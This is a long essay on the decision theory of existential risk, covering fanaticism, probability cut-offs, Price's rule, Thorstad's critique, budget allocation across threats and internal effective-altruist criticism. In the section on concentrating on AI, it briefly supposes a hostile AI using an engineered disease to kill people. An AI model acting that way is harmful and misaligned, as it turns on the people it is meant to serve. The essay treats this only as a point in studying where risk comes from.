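Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every alternative to fanaticism has a serious drawback. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further trade again multiplies the reward by ten and the probability by 0.999.

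| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 6,904 | 10^6,904 | about 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

Each trade looks worth making, because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But someone who makes all 50,000 trades has swapped a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night.

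There are three ways to respond. A person can accept that the last ticket is the best one, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A person can refuse one of the trades, which they call timidity, because it means turning down any increase in the reward, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. Or a person can say that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who also prefers the first ticket to the last might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the ticket they started with. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this third option, but they think the problems with the other two make it reasonable to take it more seriously.

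### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The oldest way to be timid is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended it recently. Supporters have proposed very different cut-offs. Thorstad (2025) reports in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and Monton 5 in 10^16. Condorcet's cut-off would remove asteroids and stellar explosions from Ord's table, but Monton's would leave the table unchanged.

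A cut-off eventually stops the devil's trades, but someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would still accept the first 9,205 before refusing the next one. They would be left with a ticket that has a 99.99% chance of failing. If the objection to fanaticism is that it recommends absurd long shots, the same objection applies to this cut-off.

Monton's main argument, as Wilkinson presents it, is that people live only once. The usual defence of maximising expected value is that someone who does so over many independent gambles will almost certainly do well on average. But a person who takes a thousand gambles in a lifetime, each with a one in a million chance of success, has only a 0.1% chance of ever winning. Wilkinson replies that the argument works better for selfish choices than for moral ones, because many people's decisions together determine what happens in the world. If a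 million people each take one such gamble independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

Another argument, from the philosopher Nick Smith, is that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a sensible rule must let people treat a probability very close to zero as zero. Wilkinson objects that the same reasoning would apply to the new rule. If people may ignore anything below ε, they should have some leeway around ε too, so they may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything.

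Cut-offs also make people ignore differences that seem to matter. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who excludes unlikely possibilities won't care if a small risk becomes much smaller or its outcome much worse. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, a government would pay nothing to reduce a threat from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 million. It would also pay no more to prevent a 1 in 20,000 chance of human extinction than to prevent the same chance of a broken window.

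For a list of threats, the most damaging problem is that the result depends on how finely someone divides them. Suppose there are 100 independent threats, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing extinction this century. All of them fall below a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, so a planner who checks them one at a time will ignore them all. But the chance that at least one happens is:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100 ≈ 0.5%

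A 1 in 200 risk of human extinction is 50 times a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, and amounts to about 40 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. A planner who applies the cut-off to each risk separately could ignore almost any danger by dividing it into small enough risks. For example, Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 existential risk from nuclear war becomes 20 negligible risks of 1 in 20,000 if the planner divides it into 20 equally likely ways for the war to start.

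### Grouping the outcomes

Defenders of cut-offs can reply that the planner should group threats by how bad the result would be. Beckstead and Thomas work out a version of this, which they call tail discounting, although they don't endorse it. The planner ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best, and ignores an outcome (except to break ties) only if the chance of a result at least that bad is below the cut-off. The same test applies at the good end. In the example, the chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction is 0.5%, so extinction counts, no matter how many separate threats could cause it.

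This fixes the problem of dividing threats. It also helps when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For example, if someone will get a random amount of extra life between zero and one year, every exact amount has a probability of zero, so a simple cut-off would exclude them all.

Tail discounting still, oddly, treats a chance just below the cut-off of creating 10^80 good lives as no better than a chance just above it of creating one, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent. A planner would also need to know whether a threat's probability was above or below the cut-off, and estimates of existential risk are not nearly precise enough for that.

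Tail discounting can still give weight to an action with a tiny effect. If extinction has a 0.5% chance and the cut-off is 0.01%, lowering the chance to 0.4999999% still counts as an improvement, because the total risk of extinction is far above the cut-off. A stricter rule would apply the cut-off to the chance that one's own action makes the difference. Most individual donors would probably fall below the cut-off under that rule, whatever the total risk.

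Thorstad quotes a reply from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest judging what society as a whole can do. They think $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. That is higher than the risk of death on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which is about 1 in a million, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet on such a ride. But if the benefit is proportional to the money, a $1,000 donation has only a 1 in 100 billion chance of making the difference, which is above Monton's cut-off but far below Borel's and Condorcet's.

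*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) also argues that ignoring tiny probabilities need not undermine longtermism, even though it protects people from Pascal's mugging. Greaves and MacAskill's figure implies respectable cost-effectiveness even without counting future people. Spending $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 8 billion people would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 per life, compared with the roughly $5,000 that GiveWell estimates for bednets. The 1 in 100,000 is a guess, however, and much of the disagreement is about such guesses.

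### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. He doesn't much trust the feeling that it must be absurd, because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

He also objects that timid theories can make the right choice depend on the past. A theory can be timid by putting an upper limit on how good the world can be, so that extra lives add less and less value as the total grows. Suppose a world with N billion good lives has a value of N/(N + 10), which can never exceed 1. A planner can create 10 billion good lives for certain or take a 50% chance of creating 30 billion. If nobody has lived before, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.375. If 90 billion good lives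 have already been lived, the certain option is worth 0.909 and the gamble 0.912. The right choice therefore depends on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt, even though the planner can't affect them. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection about lives in distant galaxies.

But fanaticism also leads to strange results. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any prize it can give. Someone who wins a million units should therefore prefer to trade them for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory has a problem like this, unless it gives up the even more obvious principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

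Reckless theories also tend to put the pursuit of infinite rewards above any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that could build a utopia and is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If it followed a reckless theory, it would probably spend nearly everything it had looking for a way to create infinite value, until it was completely certain that there was none.

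Being unsure which theory is right doesn't necessarily protect people from recklessness. If they treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximise expected value across theories, even a small credence in a reckless theory makes their choices reckless. Beckstead and Thomas think this could equally be a reason not to treat moral uncertainty that way.

I don't think anyone has found a satisfying answer to how small a probability may be ignored, but this doesn't matter for most of the risks in Ord's table. A 1 in 10 or even a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is far above all the proposed cut-offs.

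### Price's rule

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

Under his rule, the more lives a danger threatens, the lower its probability must be before we may ignore it. Suppose an inquiry into a danger costs as much as saving 100 lives by other means, and would remove the danger if it were real. The inquiry is worth holding if the danger could kill 1,000 people and its probability is above 10%, or if it could kill 8 billion and its probability is above 1 in 80 million. If the inquiry had only a 1 in 100 chance of removing the danger, the threshold for 8 billion deaths would rise to 1 in 800,000.

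Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the chance at about 1 in 100 per launch. Price suggests that society should demand at least the safety of commercial aviation when the whole species is in danger, and he puts that standard at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. This is only a rough guide, because a risk per flight isn't directly comparable with the risk from developing a technology once.

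Price also argues that the burden of proof should be uneven. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He thinks that when extinction is at stake, people who want to dismiss a warning need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it.

The obvious objection is Pascal's mugging, since anyone could claim that a project might destroy the world. Price accepts that this is reasonable and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI at present, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. He seems right, as even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI is 38,000 times his aviation figure.

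Relying on experts works less well for a danger that nobody is yet qualified to assess, such as mirror bacteria before 2024. The bar for banning a technology can also be higher than the bar for investigating a warning about it, because a ban could cause far greater losses than an inquiry.

### Thorstad's objection to the size of the stakes

The argument so far assumes vast stakes, which the philosopher David Thorstad thinks longtermists overestimate. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) starts from a calculation by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10^16 future lives. Reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

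The calculation assumes that humanity, once saved, goes on to live out the billion years. But risks recur, and even a very low one adds up. If there is a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years, the chance of surviving for a billion years is:

(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0045%

If Ord's 1 in 6 estimate applied to every century, humanity would have about a 1 in 83 million chance of lasting 10,000 years.

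Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, draws a surprising conclusion from this, that high risk can make preventing a catastrophe less valuable. Suppose the risk is r in every century, each completed century is worth v, and every catastrophe is an extinction. Someone who gets humanity through this century can expect 1/r centuries in total, worth v/r. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by f × r. The gain is therefore:

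(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The risk per century, r, cancels out. If r is 1 in 6, cutting this century's risk by 10% gives humanity an extra 1 in 60 chance of a future that lasts six centuries on average. If r is 1 in 600, the same cut gives an extra 1 in 6,000 chance of a future that averages 600 centuries. Both gains are worth a tenth of a century. In Bostrom's scenario that is 100 million lives, whereas his method would give about 170 trillion for the same cut when r is 1 in 6. If later centuries are worth steadily more (v, 2v, 3v and so on), cutting the risk by a fraction f gains f × v/r, so the gain is smaller when the risk is higher.

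Thorstad applied similar corrections to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1%. He assumed a total existential risk of 20% per century.

| Biological extinction risk per century | Original cost per life-year | With other risks included | If the cut also lasts only one century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
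| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | about $35,000 |
| 0.00016% | $1,600 | $625,000 | about $3.1 million |

*Selected from the ranges that Thorstad reports.*

He uses about $100 per life-year as the benchmark for the best global health charities. Once he includes other risks, reducing biological risk beats that benchmark only under the highest estimate of the risk. If the benefit lasts for one century, it doesn't beat the benchmark under any of the estimates.

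His objection is much weaker for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because for that person a higher risk still makes prevention more urgent. Cutting a 1 in 6 risk by 10% saves about 130 million of those people in expectation, while cutting a 1 in 600 risk by 10% saves 1.3 million.

### If the danger passes

Longtermists can reply with the time of perils hypothesis, that humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period and the risk will fall to a low level if people survive it. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in each later century, the latter being Ord's estimate for natural risks alone. If people survive this century, they can then expect about 10,000 more centuries on average. A 10% cut in this century's risk is therefore worth about 167 centuries, instead of the 0.1 it would be worth if the risk stayed at 1 in 6.

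Thorstad accepts that this would rescue the argument but doubts it is true. The versions that produce the largest values require the risk to be very high now, to drop by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for a million years or more. A smaller drop helps much less. If the risk fell only to 1% per century, the 10% cut would be worth about 1.7 centuries.

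The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable, because even a 1% chance that it is true would make the stakes high in expectation. With the figures above, 1% of 167 centuries is 1.7 centuries, still 17 times the value under constant risk.

Thorstad objects to assigning 1% without evidence. He invents a "time of carols" in which everybody in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he might give it a probability below 1 in 10^100. There are countless dramatic claims about the distant future, and since they can't all be true, most must have very low probabilities. He also warns that longtermists repeatedly assign probabilities in this way. If an argument depends on four independent claims, each with a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 10,000. The 167 centuries would then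 add less than 0.02 to the expected value.

Chappell replied that the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols, and that he had only been explaining how expected value works. In this example, the hypothesis doubles the value of the cut if its probability is about 1 in 1,700, so the disagreement is over whether the probability is well above or well below that. Humans survived for a long time before modern technology, which suggests that a low risk is at least possible. But this doesn't show how likely people are to return to that level of risk while keeping the technology.

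Tarsney (2022) reached a similar result with two models in which the effects of an action become harder to predict over time. Longtermism did well when he simply maximised expected value, but under some plausible assumptions its success depended heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical rewards.

### Risk-averse choices

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, questions a different assumption, that a long future is worth gambling on whenever its average value is positive. A long future could be wonderful, but it could also be miserable, for instance if a small group enslaved everyone else. He argues that work to prevent extinction raises the chance of both, though more so for the happy future.

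Expected value will usually favour such work, but a risk-averse person, who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, may not. Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. One version of it starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well.

Suppose a happy future is worth 100, early extinction 0 and a miserable future −100. The chances are 20%, 75% and 5%, and a project would change them to 23%, 71% and 6%. The expected value rises from 15 to 17. The risk-averse value falls:

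Before: −100 + (100 × 0.95²) + (100 × 0.20²) = −5.75

After: −100 + (100 × 0.94²) + (100 × 0.23²) = −6.35

Pettigrew concludes that a sufficiently risk-averse person should prefer to hasten extinction. He also thinks morality may require risk aversion, because a decision that affects everyone should give extra weight to the attitudes of more cautious people. He knows many readers will find the conclusion troubling, and he looks for ways to resist it.

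The result depends on the starting probabilities. If the happy future starts at 50% and extinction at 45%, the same three-point and one-point increases raise the risk-averse value from 15.25 to 16.45. The project would also appeal less to someone using Ord's definition of existential risk, which already counts a permanent dystopia as a catastrophe. That person would prefer work that makes the future better as well as longer.

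In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people should maximise expected value, because they would prefer that policy over a long series of decisions, in which good and bad luck tend to even out. This is persuasive for a charity that funds hundreds of separate health projects, but less persuasive for extinction, because there is only one human future and no later decision can make up for losing it.

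## Whether to concentrate on one threat or consider more

Two people could agree on every probability in Ord's table and still disagree about how many of the threats deserve funding, or how many deserve closer examination. These are separate decisions, since a foundation could examine fifty threats and fund work on only one, or fund work on five without examining any others. Examining a threat is usually much easier to justify than acting on it, because examination may take a few researchers a year, while action can take hundreds of people and decades.

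### The case for concentrating on AI

By Ord's estimates, reducing existential risk from AI by a thousandth would do as much good as eliminating all natural existential risk. Anyone who accepts those estimates would need a strong reason to send a talented researcher to work on supervolcanoes rather than AI.

Eevee (2022), in *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, asked other effective altruists to defend the movement's emphasis on AI. Eevee had seen arguments that AI was very dangerous, but none that it was more dangerous than everything else. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave three reasons for putting AI first, personal fit aside: the risk was at least comparable to the others, far fewer people were working on it, and it might be a single technical problem with a single solution.

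The last reason is the most distinctive. If researchers found a reliable way to give AI systems the right goals, every developer could use it, whereas governments have to keep avoiding nuclear war. But developers would have to adopt the solution, and Shah said there were reasons to think the problem was unusually hard. He also said he hadn't thought much about threats other than AI.

Shah suggested that we can put a rough limit on the danger of nuclear war because it hasn't destroyed humanity so far, and that nobody can make the same argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The limit is very loose. Two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and if the existential risk from them were 50% per century, humanity would still have had a 59% chance of surviving the 77 years since then. The risk would have to be about 95% per century for that chance to fall to 10%.

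A stronger argument for concentrating on AI is that its arrival could leave other threats less time to cause a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a superintelligent AI with the right goals could greatly reduce most other existential risks. If AI goes badly, the other risks hardly matter. If advanced AI arrives in 20 years and settles humanity's future one way or the other, nuclear war has only 20 years in which to cause an existential catastrophe, so Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the century falls to about 1 in 5,000. AI would then be 500 times as dangerous as nuclear war, up from 100 times.

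This depends heavily on the assumption that AI will settle everything. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, the figure for nuclear war is about 1 in 1,700, and AI is about 170 times as dangerous. A war before AI arrives could also make governments and companies less careful about how they build it.

Some of the danger attributed to other threats may come from AI. Eevee pointed out that a hostile AI might use an engineered disease to kill people, in which case work on AI would also reduce pandemic risk. Another participant argued that even a very large risk factor does its harm through direct threats, so someone studying such a factor would still need to think mainly about AI if AI is the largest of those threats.

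The time it takes to gain expertise is another reason to concentrate. If it takes five years to learn a field, a person who spends a 40-year career on one threat has 35 productive years, while a person who works on four has 20. This is a good reason for each person to specialise, but a movement with thousands of members can have specialists in several threats. To justify concentrating the whole movement on one threat, someone would have to show that a field needs very many people before it achieves much.

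In another forum discussion, an effective altruist argued that introductions to the movement should concentrate on AI and engineered pandemics, because newcomers will accept only so many strange ideas. He thought that a 1% chance of extinction within his lifetime, from a problem that fewer than 500 people were working on, was reason enough to act. A reader replied that one also needs a plan that would help, and that many people in both fields thought careless work could make things worse.

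Not everyone who replied to Eevee put AI first. In March 2022, a reader called weeatquince named nuclear war as the greatest existential risk for the next three years, AI for years 4 to 20, either AI or engineered pandemics for years 21 to 50, and threats nobody has thought of yet after that. On this schedule, AI became the greatest risk in about 2025 and will remain so until at least 2042. Someone could therefore support concentrating on AI now and still want a few people to look for later threats.

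### Where the next dollar does most good

The main argument against concentration is that people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first, so each further dollar achieves less. In a different discussion, one effective altruist guessed that the next $10 billion would reduce existential risk by about 1 percentage point, but that further spending would do far less.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that returns in a field with many different problems are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. He pointed to the American drug industry, where the number of new drugs approved each year stayed roughly level while spending on research grew exponentially. Similarly, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found in 1978 that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while the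 resources for science grew exponentially.

Suppose one threat carries a 10% risk and receives $500 million of spending, while another carries a 1% risk and receives $5 million. If each doubling of spending on either threat removes 5% of its current risk, the two are equally tractable.

| | Larger threat | Smaller threat |
|---|---|---|
| Current risk | 10% | 1% |
| Current spending | $500 million | $5 million |
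| Cost of the next doubling | $500 million | $5 million |
| Risk removed by that doubling | 0.5 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Average removed per $1 million | 0.001 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |

The next dollar does ten times as much good on the smaller threat, even though the larger one is ten times as dangerous. In general:

good done by the next dollar ∝ (risk × tractability) / spending

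If this value is higher for one threat, moving a dollar to it from the other helps. The two values are equal when spending is proportional to risk times tractability. If $500 million goes to the larger threat, they are equal when $50 million goes to the smaller one.

Without new money, a planner could split the existing $505 million into about $459 million for the larger threat and $46 million for the smaller one. Moving $41 million from the larger threat to the smaller one would add about 0.06 percentage points to the larger risk but remove 0.16 points from the smaller. Total risk would fall by about 0.1 points, or 8 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Diminishing returns are a reason to fund the smaller threat, but not to treat the two equally, since the larger one would still get 91% of the money.

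Ord gives a similar rule in *The Precipice*, for cases where the threats are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. Four effective altruists who spent seven weeks criticising the chapter containing this rule complained that he had hardly tried to estimate tractability. They suggested that AI might be less tractable than engineered pandemics, because scientists understand disease better and pandemics mostly require engineering and policy solutions.

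Another forum post argues that tractability usually varies much less than risk does. If doubling the effort on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, a problem a tenth as tractable would need about 1,000 times the effort to reach the same 10%. The author thinks few problems are that hard unless nobody has any idea how to approach them, as with time travel. But some threats may be like that, and if the smaller threat were a tenth as tractable as the larger one, the next dollar would do equal good on both and the original division would be right.

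### Different returns and doubtful estimates

The logarithmic pattern is only an approximation. Cotton-Barratt expected it to fail when a field is very new or nearly finished. He mentioned a study that found logarithmic returns in mature fields, but returns that grew with the square root of resources in new ones. The study measured progress by counting first-rate contributors, and he wasn't sure how good a measure that was.

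With square-root returns, spending four times as much produces twice the progress. Assuming equal tractability, the best budget for each risk is then proportional to the square of its size. A risk 10 times as large as another would get 100 times as much money, which matches the original division of $500 million and $5 million. Someone who considers existential-risk research a new field could therefore defend this budget, even though it looks badly unbalanced under logarithmic returns.

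Under constant returns, each million dollars removes the same amount of risk. If it removes 0.001 percentage points from one threat and 0.0009 from the other, the first threat should get all the money until there is no more risk to remove. A small mistake in either number could shift the entire budget to the other threat.

Some projects need a large sum before they achieve anything. When COVID-19 appeared, raising total vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference, because nobody could develop and distribute vaccines to billions of people for so little. A planner who divides $20 million equally among four projects that each need $20 million may achieve nothing.

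The risk estimates are also uncertain, but this doesn't automatically favour either threat. If the smaller threat is equally likely to carry a 2% risk or none, its average risk is still 1%, so the best division stays the same for someone who maximises expected value. The best division can change if an estimate is too high or too low on average. The optimizer's curse, for example, gives a reason to lower the less reliable estimate.

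If returns are logarithmic and both threats are equally tractable, spending 100 times as much on the larger threat is justified only if it is 100 times as dangerous. Raising the estimate of its risk from 10% to 30% would still leave the next dollar more than three times as useful on the smaller threat. Lowering the estimate for the smaller threat from 1% to 0.1% would make the 100-to-1 split right. Anyone who wanted to defend that split would therefore do better to look for reasons to doubt the 1% estimate.

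### When projects fail together

Investors spread their money among companies to avoid losing all of it at once. This reason doesn't apply to someone who cares only about expected value, because if ten projects each have a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes is one whether or not the projects tend to fail together.

If one success is enough, it matters whether projects depend on the same assumption. Ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI will develop, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 20% chance of success, and otherwise all of them fail. On average, one project still succeeds, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 45%.

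This problem isn't necessarily a reason to fund work on other threats, because funding several approaches to AI would help with it. But if the shared mistake were greatly overestimating the danger of AI, none of those approaches would do much good, and only work on other threats would guard against it.

### Finding out before spending

In a 2017 talk about the value of information, the philosopher Amanda Askell argued that people should sometimes prefer an option with less evidence behind it, because trying it will teach them more. What they learn can improve later decisions if it might change what they do.

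Suppose a planner has $100 million. Spending it on a familiar threat would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. A second, speculative threat has a 90% chance of being harmless, but if it is real, spending the same money on it would lower existential risk by 0.5 points. The expected reduction is 0.05 points, so the planner should choose the familiar threat.

But if a $1 million study could find out for certain whether the speculative threat is real, the planner should pay for it first. With constant returns, the remaining $99 million would achieve an expected reduction of:

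(0.9 × 0.099) + (0.1 × 0.495) ≈ 0.139 percentage points

This is 39% more than the planner could achieve without the study. If the study gave no false alarms but detected a real danger only one time in five, the expected reduction would still be about 0.107 points. The planner should therefore study the speculative threat, even though funding work on it would be a mistake on present evidence.

The study would waste money if its result couldn't change the decision. For instance, if the speculative threat were real but the $100 million spent on it could lower existential risk by only 0.09 points, the planner would choose the familiar threat anyway.

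It's also hard to predict whether a study will settle anything. The specialists who examined mirror bacteria agreed on a clear warning, whereas months of debate about AI produced little agreement. An unfamiliar threat that specialists have never examined together may therefore be a better subject for a short study than one they have argued about for years.

### Measures against many threats

Broad measures are attractive because they still work if the ranking of threats is wrong. Suppose a targeted project would remove 2% of the risk from AI, while a broad one would remove 1% of all existential risk. The table shows how much each would reduce total risk at three possible levels of AI risk, using Ord's estimates for the other threats.

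| | AI risk is 1% | AI risk is 10% | AI risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted project | 0.02 points | 0.18 points | 0.55 points |
| Broad project | 0.10 points | 0.18 points | 0.36 points |

*Fall in total existential risk, in percentage points.*

On Ord's estimates, the broad and targeted projects are equally good. The broad one is five times as good as the targeted one if AI is much less dangerous than he thinks, and the targeted one is about 1.5 times as good as the broad one if AI is three times as dangerous as he thinks.

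It is hard to find a project that works against every risk. Emergency food, for example, would be little help against a hostile AI. If the broad project removed 1% of every risk except AI, it would lower the total by between 0.06 and 0.09 percentage points in all three cases. Its benefit would then be more predictable, but only half as large as the targeted project's if Ord is right about AI.

The four critics of *The Precipice* wanted effective altruists to start with resilience, which meant protecting what survivors would need, such as food, water, energy and a record of human knowledge. People could turn to particular threats once resilience was acceptable, though the critics did not say how much would be enough. They admitted that this approach is brutal, because it focuses on keeping the species alive and accepts that many people might die.

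### Criticism from inside the movement

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the field's methods and narrow membership were distorting its priorities. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, who was later lead author of *Climate Endgame*, worked at a similar centre in Cambridge.

They mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the belief that technology could make people's descendants far better off than humans are, the aim of maximising total well-being, and a strong form of longtermism. They thought these values affected what researchers counted as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's early definition, for example, a billion years of peaceful and fair life on Earth without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

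Cremer and Kemp also objected to examining hazards one at a time to find which could kill everyone. Like Garfinkel, they thought speculative threats ranked above better-studied ones such as climate change partly because nobody could yet rule out the speculative ones. They warned that a field looking for one hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction".

Like Liu and colleagues, they wanted researchers to study not only hazards but also the weaknesses of societies and the dangers that people's responses could create. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. That might look safe by itself, but if a war stopped the spraying for a long time, the planet would warm very quickly.

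Cremer and Kemp wanted a longer list of threats, but they also suggested a plausibility threshold to stop researchers from spending effort on highly improbable or fictional events. This could remove some threats altogether. Such a threshold has the same difficulty as the cut-offs for tiny probabilities. Applied strictly before 2024, it might have excluded mirror bacteria.

They complained that recommendations about which risks everyone should take came from a small group of people, mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and often funded by a few billionaires. They wanted people from more backgrounds to join the field and assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge its policy recommendations. They also worried that frightened governments could use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, and pointed to a paper in which Bostrom discussed constant worldwide surveillance,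 with everyone wearing a device fitted with cameras and microphones, as protection against easily made weapons of mass destruction.

Cremer and Kemp claimed that a more varied group would also make better judgements, citing Lu Hong and Scott Page's argument that diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of the most able individuals. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson disputed that Hong and Page's theorem supports such a broad conclusion. The 2022 forecasting tournament is more directly relevant. The superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than the experts but still ranked AI first, which suggests that a group's membership affects its probability estimates more than its ranking of threats.

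In January 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published a much longer critique on the movement's forum. They had written most of it before the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors. They stayed anonymous because they thought they could lose their careers and funding if they criticized the movement openly.

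They accepted much of Cremer and Kemp's argument and applied it to grants. They wrote that the test of scale, neglectedness and tractability works well for stable problems such as malaria, but that for existential risk the inputs are mostly guesses, and the test leaves out side benefits and any harm an action itself might cause. They wanted funders to look for projects that would do fairly well under many assumptions instead of those that looked best under one. They also proposed using more expertise from outside the movement, including disaster research, and choosing some grants by lottery after rejecting the obviously bad applications.

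They thought the FTX collapse strengthened their case, and quoted the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that hardly anyone at the donor's charitable fund had foreseen the danger to the fund. Failing to notice a fraud is weak evidence about whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war, but better evidence that people who share friends and a funder can overlook the same thing.

Some replies concerned who should control the money. Critiques of EA (2023), a podcast that discussed Cremer's ideas for reform, links to a later post against some of them, *The EA community does not own its donors' money*. As the title suggests, donors have no obligation to let a movement vote on their spending. But this is only an objection to taking control away from donors, who could keep it and still pay several independent groups to check the ranking.

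Others objected to the anonymous critics' portrait of the typical member as a young, white, male graduate of an elite university. Defenders of the critique replied that the critics were describing an average and not condemning most of those traits. It is harder to tell whether a different membership would choose different threats. The critics gave reasons to expect that it would but didn't test this.

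### Rethink Priorities' models

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, has built tools that show people how their assumptions affect where they should give. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) presented some of this work, including a model that compares existential-risk projects with global health and animal welfare.

The main inputs for an existential-risk project are the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the sizes of the possible good and bad effects, the cost, and how long the effect lasts. According to Clatterbuck, surveys of existential-risk researchers typically put the effect of a good project between 0.1 and 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

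In one of the scenarios she described, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and a 55% chance that the effect is good if there is one. Suppose a good effect would lower the risk by 10 basis points per billion, and a bad one would raise it by 5. The expected reduction is:

0.2 × [(0.55 × 10) − (0.45 × 5)] = 0.65 basis points

If a bad effect would be as large as a good one, the expected reduction is 0.2 basis points, compared with 1.1 in a model that ignores the chance of doing harm. For projects like this one, the chance of backfiring can therefore matter as much as the size of the threat.

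Clatterbuck's colleague Laura Duffy tested whether existential-risk work would still look best if only the next 120 to 180 years counted. Projects that cut the risk by less than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars were roughly as cost-effective as malaria bednets, and those with much larger effects were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective. Even under the most favourable assumptions, some of which Clatterbuck called very implausible, they were only about 100 times as cost-effective.

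When the model includes the distant future, the answer depends mostly on what that future is like. Arvo Muñoz Morán combined different paths for risk and for the value of each period. A future in which risk falls after a time of perils and value grows with the cube of time was worth 110 million times as much as one in which both stay constant. An error of that size would matter far more than any disagreement between Ord and the superforecasters about AI.

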